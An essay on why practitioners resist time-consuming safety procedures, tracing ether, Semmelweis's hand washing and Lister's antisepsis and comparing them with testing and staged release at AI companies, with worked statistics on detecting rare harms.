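# Why practitioners resist safety procedures that slow their work, from surgical antisepsis to AI labs

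## What makes a safety step easy or hard to adopt

A safety step is a procedure that people add to their work to prevent harm, and it takes them extra time or effort. Surgeons scrub their hands before operating, pilots read through a checklist before take-off, and AI companies test new models before releasing them. Safety steps often spread more slowly than other new practices. *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013) recounts that surgeons in almost every European capital were using ether within four months of its first public demonstration in Boston in October 1846, whereas antisepsis, the use of chemicals to kill germs in and around a wound, took a generation to become routine. Surgery has a long history of such cases, and machine-learning teams now face a similar choice between checking their work and finishing it sooner.

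Practitioners may be slow to adopt a safety step even after it has been shown to work. The sociologist Everett Rogers gives the example of scurvy in *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003). In 1601 the English captain James Lancaster gave the sailors on one of his four ships three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other three ships had died by the halfway point of the voyage. The naval physician James Lind cured scurvy patients with oranges and lemons in 1747, but the British Navy did not adopt citrus until 1795. It readily adopted new ships and guns in the meantime, so a general dislike of novelty cannot explain the delay. Rogers points to competing remedies, each with its own supporters, and to Lind's modest position in naval medicine. The deaths from scurvy were obvious, so slow adoption cannot always be explained by hard-to-see benefits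 alone.

Unlike a new gun, a safety step burdens the person who adopts it and benefits someone else. The burden is immediate and certain, while the benefit is only probable and comes later, and usually nobody can say afterwards which patient or passenger the step saved. Gawande describes a nurse in a rural hospital in northern India who had wrapped a newborn separately from his mother in a very cold room. Holding a baby skin to skin costs nothing, and it cuts deaths among small or premature babies by a third. The nurse had learned the method in a class and had offered it, but she let the matter drop when the mother said she was too cold. The boy looked fine, but chilled babies generally do for some hours, and by the time they sicken their mothers have taken them home.

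Suppose a safety step burdens the practitioner by an amount c each time and lowers the probability of a harm of size H by p. The step is worth taking for everyone combined whenever p × H is larger than c. But the practitioner bears all of c and gets none of the benefit unless something passes part of it back to them.

### Four factors

Four factors can pass that gain back, or make the cost heavier.

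A *local success measure* is the result by which colleagues and managers judge a practitioner or team from day to day, such as operating time, a score on a standard test, or a launch date. A step that improves this measure is easy to adopt, even if safety is only a by-product. Gawande makes this point by contrasting ether, which made surgery calmer for the surgeon, with carbolic acid, which burned the surgeon's hands. The third edition of *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983) reports that American farmers adopted soil conservation very slowly because they highly valued raising production and saw conservation as working against it.

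*Professional standing*, or what earns a practitioner the respect of peers, can conflict with both profit and prudence. Some American farmers in the same period paid $30,000 to $70,000 for a tall navy-blue steel-and-glass silo visible from the road, though most agricultural experts recommended a cheaper type. Some Dutch small businessmen interviewed around 1970 turned down government aid they needed because they thought taking it would disgrace them in front of their neighbours. Practitioners may likewise resist a safety step if using it looks like admitting that their skill is not enough.

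*Outcome evidence* is data showing that a step changes the harm it is meant to prevent. It is much harder to collect than a record that staff carried out the step. A hospital can count how often staff wash their hands in a single afternoon, but to learn whether the washing prevented infections, it has to follow patients for weeks and compare them with others.

The last factor is *outside requirement or competition*. A regulator, an insurer or an employer can require a step, which takes the decision away from the person it burdens. Rogers reported in 1983 that American towns added fluoride to their water sooner where a mayor or city manager decided than where the public voted. He also concluded from experience with family-planning programmes that payments and penalties bring in more adopters, but that people who adopt a practice for the reward have less reason to keep it up. This matters for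 *compliance*, the share of occasions on which people carry out a required step, and it helps to explain *paper compliance*, where they record the step as done after skipping it or going through it only in form. Competition usually discourages a safety step, since a rival who omits it finishes first, but it can favour safety if customers can tell which supplier is safer and care enough to pay for it.

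Rogers held that how fast a new practice spreads depends largely on how potential adopters perceive five of its properties. It spreads faster if it seems better than what it replaces (relative advantage), fits with existing values and past experience (compatibility), is easy to try on a small scale (trialability), and has results that other people can easily see (observability). Complexity slows adoption. Insurance, inoculation and seat belts are examples of what he called preventive innovations, which people adopt to avoid a possible future harm. These spread slowly, in part because the reward is delayed, as Rogers argued again in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002).

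Preventive steps are harder to judge from a small trial than hybrid seed corn was. An Iowa farmer could sow one field with the new seed and look at the harvest, and every farmer in the classic study of its adoption tried it on part of his land first. Even so, the average farmer took nine years to adopt the seed after hearing about it. A surgeon can easily try a new precaution on ten patients, but unless the effect is enormous, the results won't show whether it works.

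In the studies that Rogers collected in 1983, the five properties accounted for between 49% and 87% of the variation in the speed of adoption. But most of the people in those studies were American commercial farmers, and the researchers generally asked about perceptions after the decision to adopt, when satisfied users had reason to speak well of what they had chosen. The support for trialability and observability was also weaker than for the other three. The five properties are a good list of things to examine, but they are less reliable for predicting adoption.

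The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's efficiency-thoroughness trade-off holds that people and organisations nearly always have to divide limited time between preparing a task and doing it. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, gives the example of approach controllers at Frankfurt airport, who save about 1.7 seconds by shortening the standard wording of an instruction to pilots. At peak times the airport handles more than 50 arrivals an hour, with about 14 transmissions for each, so saving just one second per transmission frees more than 11 minutes of radio time every hour. A controller who followed the rule and spoke every word would delay traffic. New safety steps also add to those already in place. Emergency surgery on a broken hip, for example, already falls under some 75 guidelines and policies.

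Hollnagel considers such shortcuts normal and usually harmless, and thinks work would stall without them. *Push and Pull* (2009), a review of his book in AeroSafety World, explains that when employees follow every written procedure to the letter, output drops so far that "work-to-rule" serves as a mild form of strike. His list of informal rules includes "it will be checked later by someone else" and "we must get this done before someone else beats us to it". A critic could fairly object that the principle fits any conduct, since a skipped check and a completed one both count as trade-offs. The principle is still useful because it directs attention to the pressures that set the balance rather than to the character of the person who skipped the check. It also explains why managers often, and unfairly, praise speed until something goes wrong and then ask why nobody was thorough.

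### Why a further gain becomes hard to see

Of the four factors, outcome evidence is the one that lends itself to calculation. Suppose a surgeon wants to know whether a new step lowers the death rate, and compares a group of patients treated without it to an equal group treated with it. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual formula for the number of patients n needed in each group:

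n = [ z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the step, and p̄ is their average. The two z values depend on how sure the surgeon wants to be. By convention, z₁ is 1.96, which limits the chance of seeing an effect where none exists to 5% (the significance level), and z₂ is 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power of the study).

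Joseph Lister reported that deaths after amputation fell from roughly 45% to 15% after he introduced antisepsis. For a fall of that size, the numerator is (1.96 × 0.648 + 0.84 × 0.612)², or about 3.19. Dividing by 0.30², or 0.09, gives 35.4, so 36 patients in each group are enough. For a fall from 1.5% to 0.8%, as in the best-known study of a surgical checklist, the same calculation gives about 3,640 per group. The table adds two cases in between and shows how long a single surgeon doing 200 such operations a year would need to fill both groups.

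| Death rate without the step | Death rate with it | Patients in each group | Time for one surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 15% | 36 | about 4 months |
| 15% | 5% | 141 | about 17 months |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | about 1,550 | about 16 years |
| 1.5% | 0.8% | about 3,640 | about 36 years |

In each of the first three rows, the step prevents two out of three deaths. Only the starting risk changes, and that alone raises the number of patients more than fortyfold. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the two groups differ only in the step. A surgeon who compares this year's patients with last year's is using a historical control, and anything else that changed in the meantime (the mix of patients, the nursing, the ward) can create a difference or hide one.

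Real caseloads are smaller than 200 a year. In June 2013 the National Health Service in England began to publish death rates for individual surgeons, and Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016), in *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, calculated how likely such figures were to identify a surgeon with a high death rate. The median surgeon removing colon cancers had reported 55 operations over three years, and the national death rate was 3%. At that caseload, a surgeon with three times the national rate had about a one-in-five chance of standing out. For thyroid and weight-loss surgery, where fewer than one patient in a thousand died, a whole career would probably be too short to identify a surgeon with five times the average rate. Since even a tripled death rate usually goes undetected, individual surgeons cannot expect to notice from their own results that a precaution has cut deaths by a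 third.

A clean record misleads in a related way. If an accident has probability p on each occasion, the chance of no accidents in n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three. After n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from the then new keyhole operations. The paper examined well-known published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The highest rate of such disasters still compatible with the results ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

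Hollnagel retells a case from 1931 in which a sawmill worker lost a thumb after pushing a board past a circular saw with his fingers instead of using a push stick as instructed. He protested that he had always worked that way, about twenty times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times, and had never been hurt. By the rule of three, his record was consistent with a risk of up to 1 in 500 per cut, or an average of one injury every 25 working days at twenty cuts a day. He could not judge from his experience, extensive as it was, whether the push stick was worth the trouble.

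Whole institutions make the same mistake. The medical news service MDedge reported a comparison between hospitals that had recorded no deaths from a given operation and other hospitals. In later results, the zero-death hospitals did about as well as the others on most of the operations but worse on pancreatic cancer removal, where 11.2% of their patients died, compared with 8.7% elsewhere. The zero-death hospitals had also done fewer operations, which largely explains why they had recorded no deaths.

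The safer the work already is, the harder it is for any one practitioner to see a further gain. Their own experience, which they rightly trust in most things, is little help in judging this. A surgeon who tries a precaution for a year and reports no noticeable difference is telling the truth, and may even be right to doubt the precaution, since a useless one would look the same. Pooling results from many practitioners can show whether a step helps, but someone needs the authority or the money to collect them. Another option, which Harrison and colleagues recommend, is to count something more common than death, such as infections or readmissions. This gives an answer sooner, but the common outcome may not track the one that matters.

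### Safety steps at an AI company

The AI systems most people have used are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can increasingly carry out tasks on a computer unaided. A company trains such a model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. The company then trains it further on worked examples and graded answers, so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. The company could in principle start selling the model as soon as this training ends. But no engineer wrote the model's behaviour line by line, so staff have to test it to find out how it behaves.

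An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and a company may run it before or after release. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a score at the end, and a high score helps to sell the model. In safety evaluations, testers check whether the model gives real help to someone who wants to build a weapon or break into a network, and whether it deceives its users or goes beyond its task. Software can run some of these tests in hours, but others take specialists weeks of trying to provoke bad behaviour. A bad result delays the launch because it leads to more training, more filters and another round of tests.

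The rule of three applies to model evaluations as it does to surgical operations. If testers send a model 1,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000, even if the test requests resemble those of real users. If users then send a million such requests, up to 3,000 could get a harmful answer. This is the reasoning behind staged deployment, in which a company first releases a model to a few users, or with some functions switched off, and widens access as evidence comes in. Early use provides a far larger sample than any laboratory test, and any failure affects fewer people. In the meantime, the company gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival.

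Two further steps are documents, the safety framework and the system card. A safety framework is a company's published rules for which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. For example, it might bar the company from selling a model that could give serious help with biological weapons until certain protections are in place. Writing the rule in advance matters because the people who apply it will be under pressure to launch. In most cases, however, the company also judges its own compliance and can revise the framework. In a system card, the company reports a model's tests and known risks, usually on the day of release. Customers and outside researchers can read what the company looked for and found, but they have to take its word for the results unless independent testers also had access to the model.

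## Speed as surgical skill, and the reception of ether and hand washing, 1820 to 1866

In the early nineteenth century surgeons operated on conscious patients, and every extra minute added to the danger. They had no effective pain relief to limit shock, the collapse that can follow a severe injury, and no adequate way to control bleeding, as Brown explains in *Surgery and Emotion* (2018). They seldom opened the abdomen, chest or skull, and their major operations were mostly amputations and lithotomies (cutting into the bladder to remove a stone). In 1824 an anonymous correspondent of The Lancet, then a new medical journal, described three London surgeons probing a screaming boy in turn for twenty minutes before his lithotomy began, and wrote that every additional moment under the instruments lowered a patient's chances.

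Speed was therefore a sensible measure of skill, and any spectator with a watch could apply it. A slow surgeon endangered both his patient and his own reputation. In 1828 Bransby Cooper of Guy's Hospital spent nearly an hour on a lithotomy that should have taken ten minutes. He could not find the stone, called on his attendants for help and kept explaining himself to the audience. The patient later died. The Lancet reported the operation as a tragedy in three acts, and Cooper sued its editor, Thomas Wakley, for libel. He won, but with reduced damages. Wakley held that the public had a right to know how a hospital surgeon did his work.

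Speed also brought fame. Many hospitals let the public watch operations alongside students and visiting doctors, and London surgeons knew that a performance in the theatre could make or ruin their private practice. Schlich (2015), in *'The Days of Brilliancy are Past'*, uses the historian Peter Stanley's phrase "mystique of speed" to describe the ideal of the time. Robert Liston, the most celebrated surgeon of the period, could reportedly amputate an arm at the shoulder in twelve or fifteen seconds. William Fergusson played the violin to keep the fingers of his left hand supple.

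The reported operating times are somewhat uncertain. *Nerve in Surgery*, published in the medical weekly *The Hospital* in 1911, credited Fergusson with a twelve-second thigh amputation, but it appeared more than sixty years after ether made such speed unnecessary. It is also unclear which parts of an operation the times covered. Schlich gives ninety seconds for the cutting alone in an arm amputation, and after a thigh amputation the surgeon commonly still had eleven blood vessels to tie.

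The best-known story about Liston is probably false. In it, he amputates a leg so fast that he also cuts off two of his assistant's fingers and slashes a spectator's coat. The patient, the assistant and the spectator all die, the spectator of fright. *Robert Liston Pioneer and visionary*, an article in the magazine of the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh, found no primary source for the story. The article also describes a real failure in 1841, when Liston cut into a swelling in a boy's neck that his house surgeon had suspected was an aneurysm, a weakened and bulging artery. The house surgeon was right, and the boy died. The house surgeon published his own account of the case. Critics pursued Liston over it for the rest of his life, and they would hardly have overlooked three deaths from one operation.

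About 15% of Liston's patients died after amputations between 1835 and 1840, compared with 41% in London hospitals generally, where a medical society counted 55 deaths in 134 amputations of the thigh and leg between 1837 and 1843. The Edinburgh obstetrician James Young Simpson quoted that count in *Anesthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform and Ether in Surgery, Midwifery, Etc*. Liston's speed may explain some of the gap, but he also insisted on a clean apron, instruments and sponges for each patient, and advised operating only on people who expected to recover. The two figures may also cover different mixes of limbs. Nobody at the time could have said how much speed contributed.

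Before ether, speed was the most visible measure of a surgeon but not the only one, and many surgeons distrusted display. James Wardrop told his students in the early 1830s that operating quickly for effect was a "pitiful ambition", and Charles Bell advised making the incision for a lithotomy slowly and deliberately. The American surgeon Henry Bigelow complained in 1850 that spectacular operations could build a practice better than routine treatment, even when they killed the patient. From the 1820s some surgeons also practiced what they called conservative surgery, cutting out a diseased joint and leaving the limb in place. Removing an elbow joint could take fifteen minutes.

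### Ether

Ether reached London about two months after the Boston demonstration. On 19 December 1846 the dentist James Robinson used it to extract a tooth, and on 21 December Liston tried it at University College. *How Ether Transformed Surgery from a Race against the Clock* (Fitzharris, 2017) reports that nobody in Liston's audience would volunteer to test the inhaler. His colleague William Squire ordered the theatre porter to breathe from it instead, and the porter leapt off the table and ran out cursing.

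Liston then amputated the leg of Frederick Churchill, a butler with a chronic bone infection, while two assistants stood by to hold him down if the ether failed. Liston told the audience to time him and removed the leg in 28 seconds. Churchill woke a few minutes later and asked when the operation would begin. Timing the amputation of an unconscious patient looks like an old habit, though speed was still of some use because ether did not stop bleeding and surgeons did not yet know how long its effect would last. Even in the 1850s John Snow, the leading English specialist in anaesthesia, sometimes put a patient to sleep and left for his next case, trusting the surgeon to finish before the patient woke.

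Surgeons gained from ether at once. The Boston surgeon John Collins Warren, whose book *Etherization* appeared in 1848, welcomed the end of the "agonizing screams" he was used to hearing. A still, silent patient also gave the surgeon time to attempt longer and more complex operations. One trial was nearly enough to convince a doubter, because a surgeon who had operated on hundreds of struggling patients could see the difference without statistics. Ether also added to the profession's prestige, at least in the United States, where it gave medicine "the luster of science", according to Donnelley's thesis *Power and Mysticism in the Introduction of Anesthesia in Nineteenth Century America* (1998).

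Ether met opposition, as did chloroform, which Simpson introduced in 1847. A reviewer in *Anæsthesia, or the Employment of Chloroform in Surgery and Midwifery* attacked three eminent men for doubting that doctors should prevent the pain of operations at all. One was Bransby Cooper, whose patient had endured nearly an hour of such pain in 1828. According to Coulehan's 1998 summary of *A Calculus of Suffering*, the historian Martin Pernick's study of anaesthesia in America, others thought that pain strengthened people or was a punishment from God, or that a doctor who made a patient unconscious was abusing his power.

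Some patients died under anaesthesia, especially with chloroform. In one *Discussion on Anæsthesia*, a speaker compared a recent death at St Bartholomew's Hospital with more than nine thousand administrations. At that rate, a surgeon doing 200 operations a year would see about one such death in 45 years. Many safety steps have benefits that are too infrequent for an individual practitioner to notice, but with anaesthesia the benefit was plain in every operation and the risk was hard to see.

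Early failures might have turned surgeons against anaesthesia, because they could rarely tell what had killed a patient. A review of *On Etherization, or the Inhalation of the Vapour of Ether* retold the case of an eighteen-month-old boy who died suddenly the morning after an apparently successful lithotomy in 1822. The post-mortem found nothing wrong. The reviewer observed that everyone would have blamed ether if the surgeon had used it. Simpson narrowly avoided a similar coincidence with chloroform. He had arranged to give it for a surgical operation but could not attend, and the patient died on the table without it, according to *Ether Anesthesia, Its History and Semi-Centennial Anniversary*.

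Historians disagree about how long doubts about anaesthesia lasted. Zuck (2007), an anaesthetist reviewing Stephanie Snow's history of Victorian anaesthesia, contrasts her view with Richard Ellis's. Ellis thought that a run of failed attempts threatened the use of ether for at most two months, until John Snow designed an inhaler that controlled the dose. Stephanie Snow sees up to twenty years of uncertainty. She cites a period in 1854 when Fergusson operated less often under anaesthesia, which she attributes to alarm over chloroform deaths. Zuck replies that the numbers are small and that hospitals reduce their operating lists for many reasons, but he also quotes Joseph Lister, who wrote in 1862 that fear of deaths kept anaesthesia scarce in parts of the United Kingdom.

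The views that ether spread quickly and that it spread slowly can both be right, if one measures first trials and the other routine use. Surgeons in most places had tried ether within months, but they did not use it on everyone. The hospital records Pernick studied show that American surgeons chose who should have it, partly because they believed that women, white people and the well-off felt more pain than men, Black people and the poor. Snow notes in *Surgery and Anaesthesia* (2018) that patterns of use continued to differ widely until the middle of the twentieth century.

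Surgeons also accepted anaesthesia when they had all the evidence they needed that it relieved pain but only conflicting evidence on whether it saved lives. Simpson collected 284 thigh amputations without ether, of which 107 were fatal (38%), and 145 with it, of which 37 were fatal (26%). If ether made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. But Simpson was an advocate who pooled cases from many hospitals and years, so other differences between the groups could account for the gap. At Massachusetts General Hospital, where the Boston demonstration had taken place, the death rate from amputation rose from 19% before ether to 23% afterwards. Fitzharris attributes the general worsening in these years to surgeons operating more often, in dirtier theatres. By 1849 a reviewer of *Etherization in Surgery, with Surgical Remarks* nevertheless treated it as settled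 that no surgeon should withhold anaesthesia from a severe operation without a special reason.

### Hand washing in Vienna

In May 1847, five months after Liston's operation, Ignaz Semmelweis began making doctors and students at the Vienna General Hospital wash their hands in chlorinated lime. He was an assistant physician in the maternity department, where many women died of childbed fever, an infection that followed childbirth. That March a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, had died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy. Semmelweis read Kolletschka's autopsy report and recognised the same disease that killed the mothers. He concluded that doctors and students were carrying matter from corpses to the maternity ward on their hands, and that soap did not remove it.

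The hospital's two maternity clinics gave him an unusually good comparison. Women entered one or the other according to the day they arrived. Since about 1840, one clinic had trained only medical students, who took part in autopsies, and the other only midwives, who did not. Both clinics served the same city and shared the same air, so a bad season or an unhealthy climate could not easily explain a lasting difference between them.

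The table gives the yearly counts from Semmelweis's *Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861). The figures for 1848, the first full year of chlorine washing, also appear in Sinclair's biography *Semmelweis. His Life and his Doctrine* (1909).

| Year | Students' clinic: deaths / births | Death rate | Midwives' clinic: deaths / births | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 / 3,036 | 7.8% | 86 / 2,442 | 3.5% |
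| 1842 | 518 / 3,287 | 15.8% | 202 / 2,659 | 7.6% |
| 1843 | 274 / 3,060 | 9.0% | 164 / 2,739 | 6.0% |
| 1844 | 260 / 3,157 | 8.2% | 68 / 2,956 | 2.3% |
| 1845 | 241 / 3,492 | 6.9% | 66 / 3,241 | 2.0% |
| 1846 | 459 / 4,010 | 11.4% | 105 / 3,754 | 2.8% |
| 1848 | 45 / 3,556 | 1.3% | 43 / 3,219 | 1.3% |

Semmelweis wrote that the students' clinic had five times the death rate of the midwives' clinic in 1846, which slightly overstated the difference, since his own counts make it about four times. The gap was still large, and older records strengthen the pattern. *Semmelweis és a statisztikai tudomány* (Mádai, 1970) groups the hospital's figures by period. The two clinics had similar death rates, about 6.5% and 5.6%, from 1833, when the hospital divided its maternity department, until it separated the students from the midwives. The rates diverged after the separation and converged again after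 hand washing began.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the effect of hand washing. The death rate also fell in the midwives' clinic, from 2.8% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848, so something besides the students' washing was probably helping. But the rate in the students' clinic fell much further, by ten percentage points. By the formula given earlier, about 90 births before the change and 90 after would have been enough to detect a ten-point drop, and the students' clinic delivered 90 women in little more than a week. The formula ignores the fact that infections come in clusters, but even if Semmelweis needed ten times as many births, he would have had them in three months.

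Washing took time, irritated the skin and had to be repeated. By September 1847 some students and junior doctors were already neglecting it. Semmelweis's explanation was harder to bear than the inconvenience, because it meant that doctors had been killing their patients, and he included himself. It also meant that midwives, whom doctors regarded as their inferiors, had safer hands.

Semmelweis's colleagues had other grounds for doubt. Many believed that childbed fever had several causes, including something in the atmosphere, but he attributed nearly every case to decaying matter that nobody could see. Critics called this poor science, and he had no germ theory with which to answer them. Friends announced his results early, but he did not publish his own full account until fourteen years after the discovery, so for years doctors elsewhere knew of his claim mainly at second hand. An obstetrician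 who attended fifty births a year and lost perhaps one mother could not check his claim from experience.

Semmelweis, an assistant on a fixed contract that ended in 1849, also lacked the rank to make others investigate. He suggested that a commission compare individual deaths with the record of which doctors and students had been dissecting, but "higher authorities" stopped it, as he recalled in a passage quoted in *The short unhappy life of Ignaz Semmelweis*. He did not make allies easily, and the James Lind Library's *Ignaz Phillip Semmelweis studies of death in childbirth* describes him as difficult, dogmatic and intolerant. It is hard to know how much his manner mattered, since a more tactful man would still have had to tell his superiors the same thing.

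Later results were not as good as those of 1848. Between 1848 and 1859 the death rate averaged 3.6% in the students' clinic and 3.1% in the midwives'. Critics could point to the return of the fever, but the large gap between the clinics did not return, which suggests that Vienna kept up at least some of the new precautions after Semmelweis left. Joseph Späth, a Viennese obstetrician whom Semmelweis had counted among his chief opponents, had accepted his view by 1864. Späth remarked that nearly all obstetricians were by then convinced, though few admitted it openly. Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865.

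### Gawande's explanation

Gawande's *Slow Ideas* gives two reasons why ether spread faster than antisepsis. Ether helped the surgeon, while antisepsis did not. Ether also immediately removed a visible problem, pain, whereas germs were invisible and did their harm after the operation. Semmelweis's case is a useful test of both reasons because his figures were stronger than most of the evidence surgeons had for anything in the 1840s.

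The difference in burden fits the reception of both ether and hand washing well. Ether took a few minutes to give and sometimes failed, but it spared the surgeon a struggle with the patient. Chlorine washing made the doctor's hands sore, and its only benefit was fewer deaths, which he might not connect with the washing. Professional standing fits less well, because a practitioner does not necessarily defend the measure of skill that made his name. Ether threatened to make a surgeon's speed less valuable, yet Liston, who had the most to lose, was among the first to use it and wrote enthusiastically about it to a colleague in Edinburgh. He may have been thinking of the patients he could now help, or of the credit for being early.

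Doctors in Vienna could see that childbed fever was killing their patients. In 1846 more than one mother a day died in the students' clinic, usually soon after the birth. But doctors could not see the link between a particular examination and a particular death, because most of the women they examined with unwashed hands survived. Only someone who compared the totals could see the link. Surgeons who used ether needed no such comparison, because they saw its effect within minutes.

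Two cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most. Ether and hand washing also differed in the rank of their promoters, how quickly they were reported in print, whether they clashed with accepted theory, and whether accepting them meant blaming the profession. Any one of these could explain why ether caught on quickly and hand washing slowly. Gawande considers some rival explanations, including money and technical difficulty, and argues that they do not separate ether from antisepsis. His argument is fair, but it rests on the same small comparison, and he chose the pair because the contrast was so sharp. An earlier case in Boston partly tests whether place and personality mattered. In 1843, three years before ether was introduced there, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes urged doctors to adopt cleaner habits to prevent childbed fever. He was not an outsider, as Semmelweis was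 in Vienna, but he too outraged obstetricians, particularly in Philadelphia.

Conservative surgery comes close to separating the effect of visible results from the effect of added work, because it made the surgeon's work harder but had results anyone could see. Removing an elbow joint instead of amputating the arm took perhaps ten times as long, before 1846 on a conscious patient, and the surgeon gave up the chance of a quick and impressive amputation. Many surgeons did it anyway. The case is not a clean test, because the operation also gave them another way to show their skill, but they could see that it had saved the arm of each patient who survived.

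## Lister's carbolic acid system and the dispute over its results, 1867 to 1880

Joseph Lister, a surgeon at the Glasgow Royal Infirmary, also began by trying to save limbs. He treated many compound fractures, in which a wound runs from the broken bone through the skin. Simple fractures, which leave the skin whole, were seldom fatal, but compound fractures often became infected, and the surgeon then had to amputate or risk the patient's life. Most surgeons thought that oxygen made the blood in the wound decay, and nobody could keep oxygen out. The French chemist Louis Pasteur instead traced decay to living particles in the air, and Lister reasoned that he could prevent it by killing the particles, without keeping out the air. Lister recounts in *The Collected Papers of Joseph, Baron Lister* (1909) that he read in 1864 that carbolic acid had removed the smell from Carlisle's sewage. He first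 tried the acid on a patient in March 1865.

### The procedure and its costs

In 1866 one of Lister's resident assistants, known as house surgeons, began by squeezing the clotted blood out of the wound. He then dipped a rag in undiluted carbolic acid and used forceps to push it into every part of the wound he could reach. The acid and blood formed a crust. He laid more acid-soaked lint on top, covered it with sheet tin to stop the acid from evaporating, and put the limb in splints. Every day for two or three weeks he lifted the tin and dabbed fresh acid on the crust, and every morning and night he changed a hot wet cloth around the limb. The acid soothed the wound but blistered the surrounding skin, and sometimes the acid itself caused pus.

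By the summer of 1867 Lister preferred to dress wounds with a carbolic acid putty. An attendant mixed one part of acid with four parts of boiled linseed oil, stirred in powdered chalk until the mixture was stiff, and spread it a quarter of an inch thick on a sheet of tin. At each daily change he had a second sheet ready, and he covered the opening with a rag soaked in acid and oil as soon as the old sheet came off, so that no live germ could reach the wound. One man with an abscess from diseased bone needed these dressings from February to July, though for months the wound discharged only a drop or two of fluid a day.

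Lister went on to use a wash of one part acid to 20 or 40 parts water for surgical incisions. By 1870 he was wrapping wounds in a plaster made with lac, a resin, and he later switched to layered gauze dressings. In 1871 he added a machine that sprayed dilute acid over the patient during the operation. *The 'New World of Surgery'* (Brown, 2022) describes the spray as the symbol of the system. But its value was doubtful, and surgeons had largely stopped using it before its final abandonment in 1887.

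Lister wrote that the putty gave the surgeon "very little trouble", since a nurse or a convalescent patient could make it. Unlike a doctor working alone, he also had house surgeons to do much of the dressing. In a 2014 article for the James Lind Library, the historian Ulrich Tröhler notes that rival methods, such as strict cleanliness or leaving the wound open to fresh air, were cheaper and quicker and suited emergencies better. Sampson Gamgee, a Birmingham surgeon who had been Lister's classmate, objected to changing the dressing under the spray every time discharge showed through. He thought it hurt the patient, burdened the surgeon and denied the wound the rest it needed.

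Lister's constant revision of his system was a further burden on surgeons. He regarded each change as an improvement, while his critics took it as proof that the earlier version had been defective. Worboys (2013), in *Joseph Lister and the performance of antiseptic surgery*, sides with Lister's followers on this point and argues that Lister's long, minutely detailed papers were meant to let other surgeons copy his methods. But a surgeon who tested the putty for a year and reported poor results could expect to be told that Lister no longer used it that way.

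### Lister's evidence

Lister's first paper, published in The Lancet in 1867, described eleven compound fractures, seven of them his own cases and four his colleagues'. Tröhler counts two deaths among the eleven, but Lister describes one death and one amputation. The man who died was a 57-year-old quarry labourer. His thigh had healed well enough for Lister to remove the splints, but a sharp piece of bone then wore a hole in the main artery behind the knee, and he bled to death four months after the accident. Surgeons of the time would have thought one or two deaths in eleven an excellent result.

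The eleven numbered cases were not a complete series. Lister mentioned the attempt of March 1865 but did not number it, because he had come to believe it failed through "improper management". He also did not number two fractures with small wounds, although both did well.

Lister judged success mainly by the state of the wound. One patient, a labourer kicked by a horse, had no pus in his wound on the fourth day, when it would normally have appeared. Lister left Glasgow confident of a cure, but returned to find that the man had lost his leg to hospital gangrene, a spreading infection common on surgical wards. He admitted that others might think less of the case because it ended badly, but he considered it conclusive evidence that the acid worked. His reasoning was sound as to whether carbolic acid prevented early decay in a wound, but surgeons deciding whether to use the method also needed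 to know how many patients kept their limbs and their lives.

In 1870 Lister published figures for amputations in his wards. In 1864 and 1866, before the antiseptic period, 16 of 35 patients died, and from 1867 to 1869, during it, 6 of 40 died. Lister warned that the numbers were "too small for a satisfactory statistical comparison". The Bodleian Libraries' *On the Effects of the Antiseptic System*, a teaching sheet that reprints his table, calls this the first use of statistics to support an antiseptic, which overlooks Semmelweis's earlier work.

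A chi-square test, which statisticians devised decades later, can show whether he was right. The test compares the observed deaths with the number to expect if the treatment made no difference. Altogether 22 of the 75 patients died, or 29%. At that rate about 10 of the first 35 patients and 12 of the later 40 should have died, instead of 16 and 6. For a table with two groups and two outcomes, the size of the discrepancy is

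χ² = N(ad − bc)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where a and b are the deaths and survivors before the change, c and d are the deaths and survivors after it, and N is the total. This gives 75 × (16 × 34 − 19 × 6)² ÷ (35 × 40 × 22 × 53), or about 8.5. If the treatment had no effect, a discrepancy at least this large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.004).

So Lister was too modest about the size of his sample, as the medical researcher J. P. Bull pointed out in 1959. But the test assumes that each patient's outcome was independent of the others', and infections spread between patients. Lister had noticed that when nearly every bed held a patient with an open sore, gangrene and blood poisoning were sure to appear in the ward. Clustered deaths provide less evidence than the same number of independent deaths, so the true odds against chance were lower than 250 to 1.

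Lister put most weight on amputations of the arm and hand, because these patients lost little blood and suffered little shock, so their deaths were usually due to infection. Six of twelve died before the antiseptic period and one of twelve during it. In an exact version of the test, which suits small numbers, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time. This comparison was therefore statistically weaker than the one he apologised for.

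### Why the figures did not settle the cause

Lister's earlier patients were historical controls, and much besides the dressings had changed between 1864 and 1869. A low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups, but it cannot show which change caused it.

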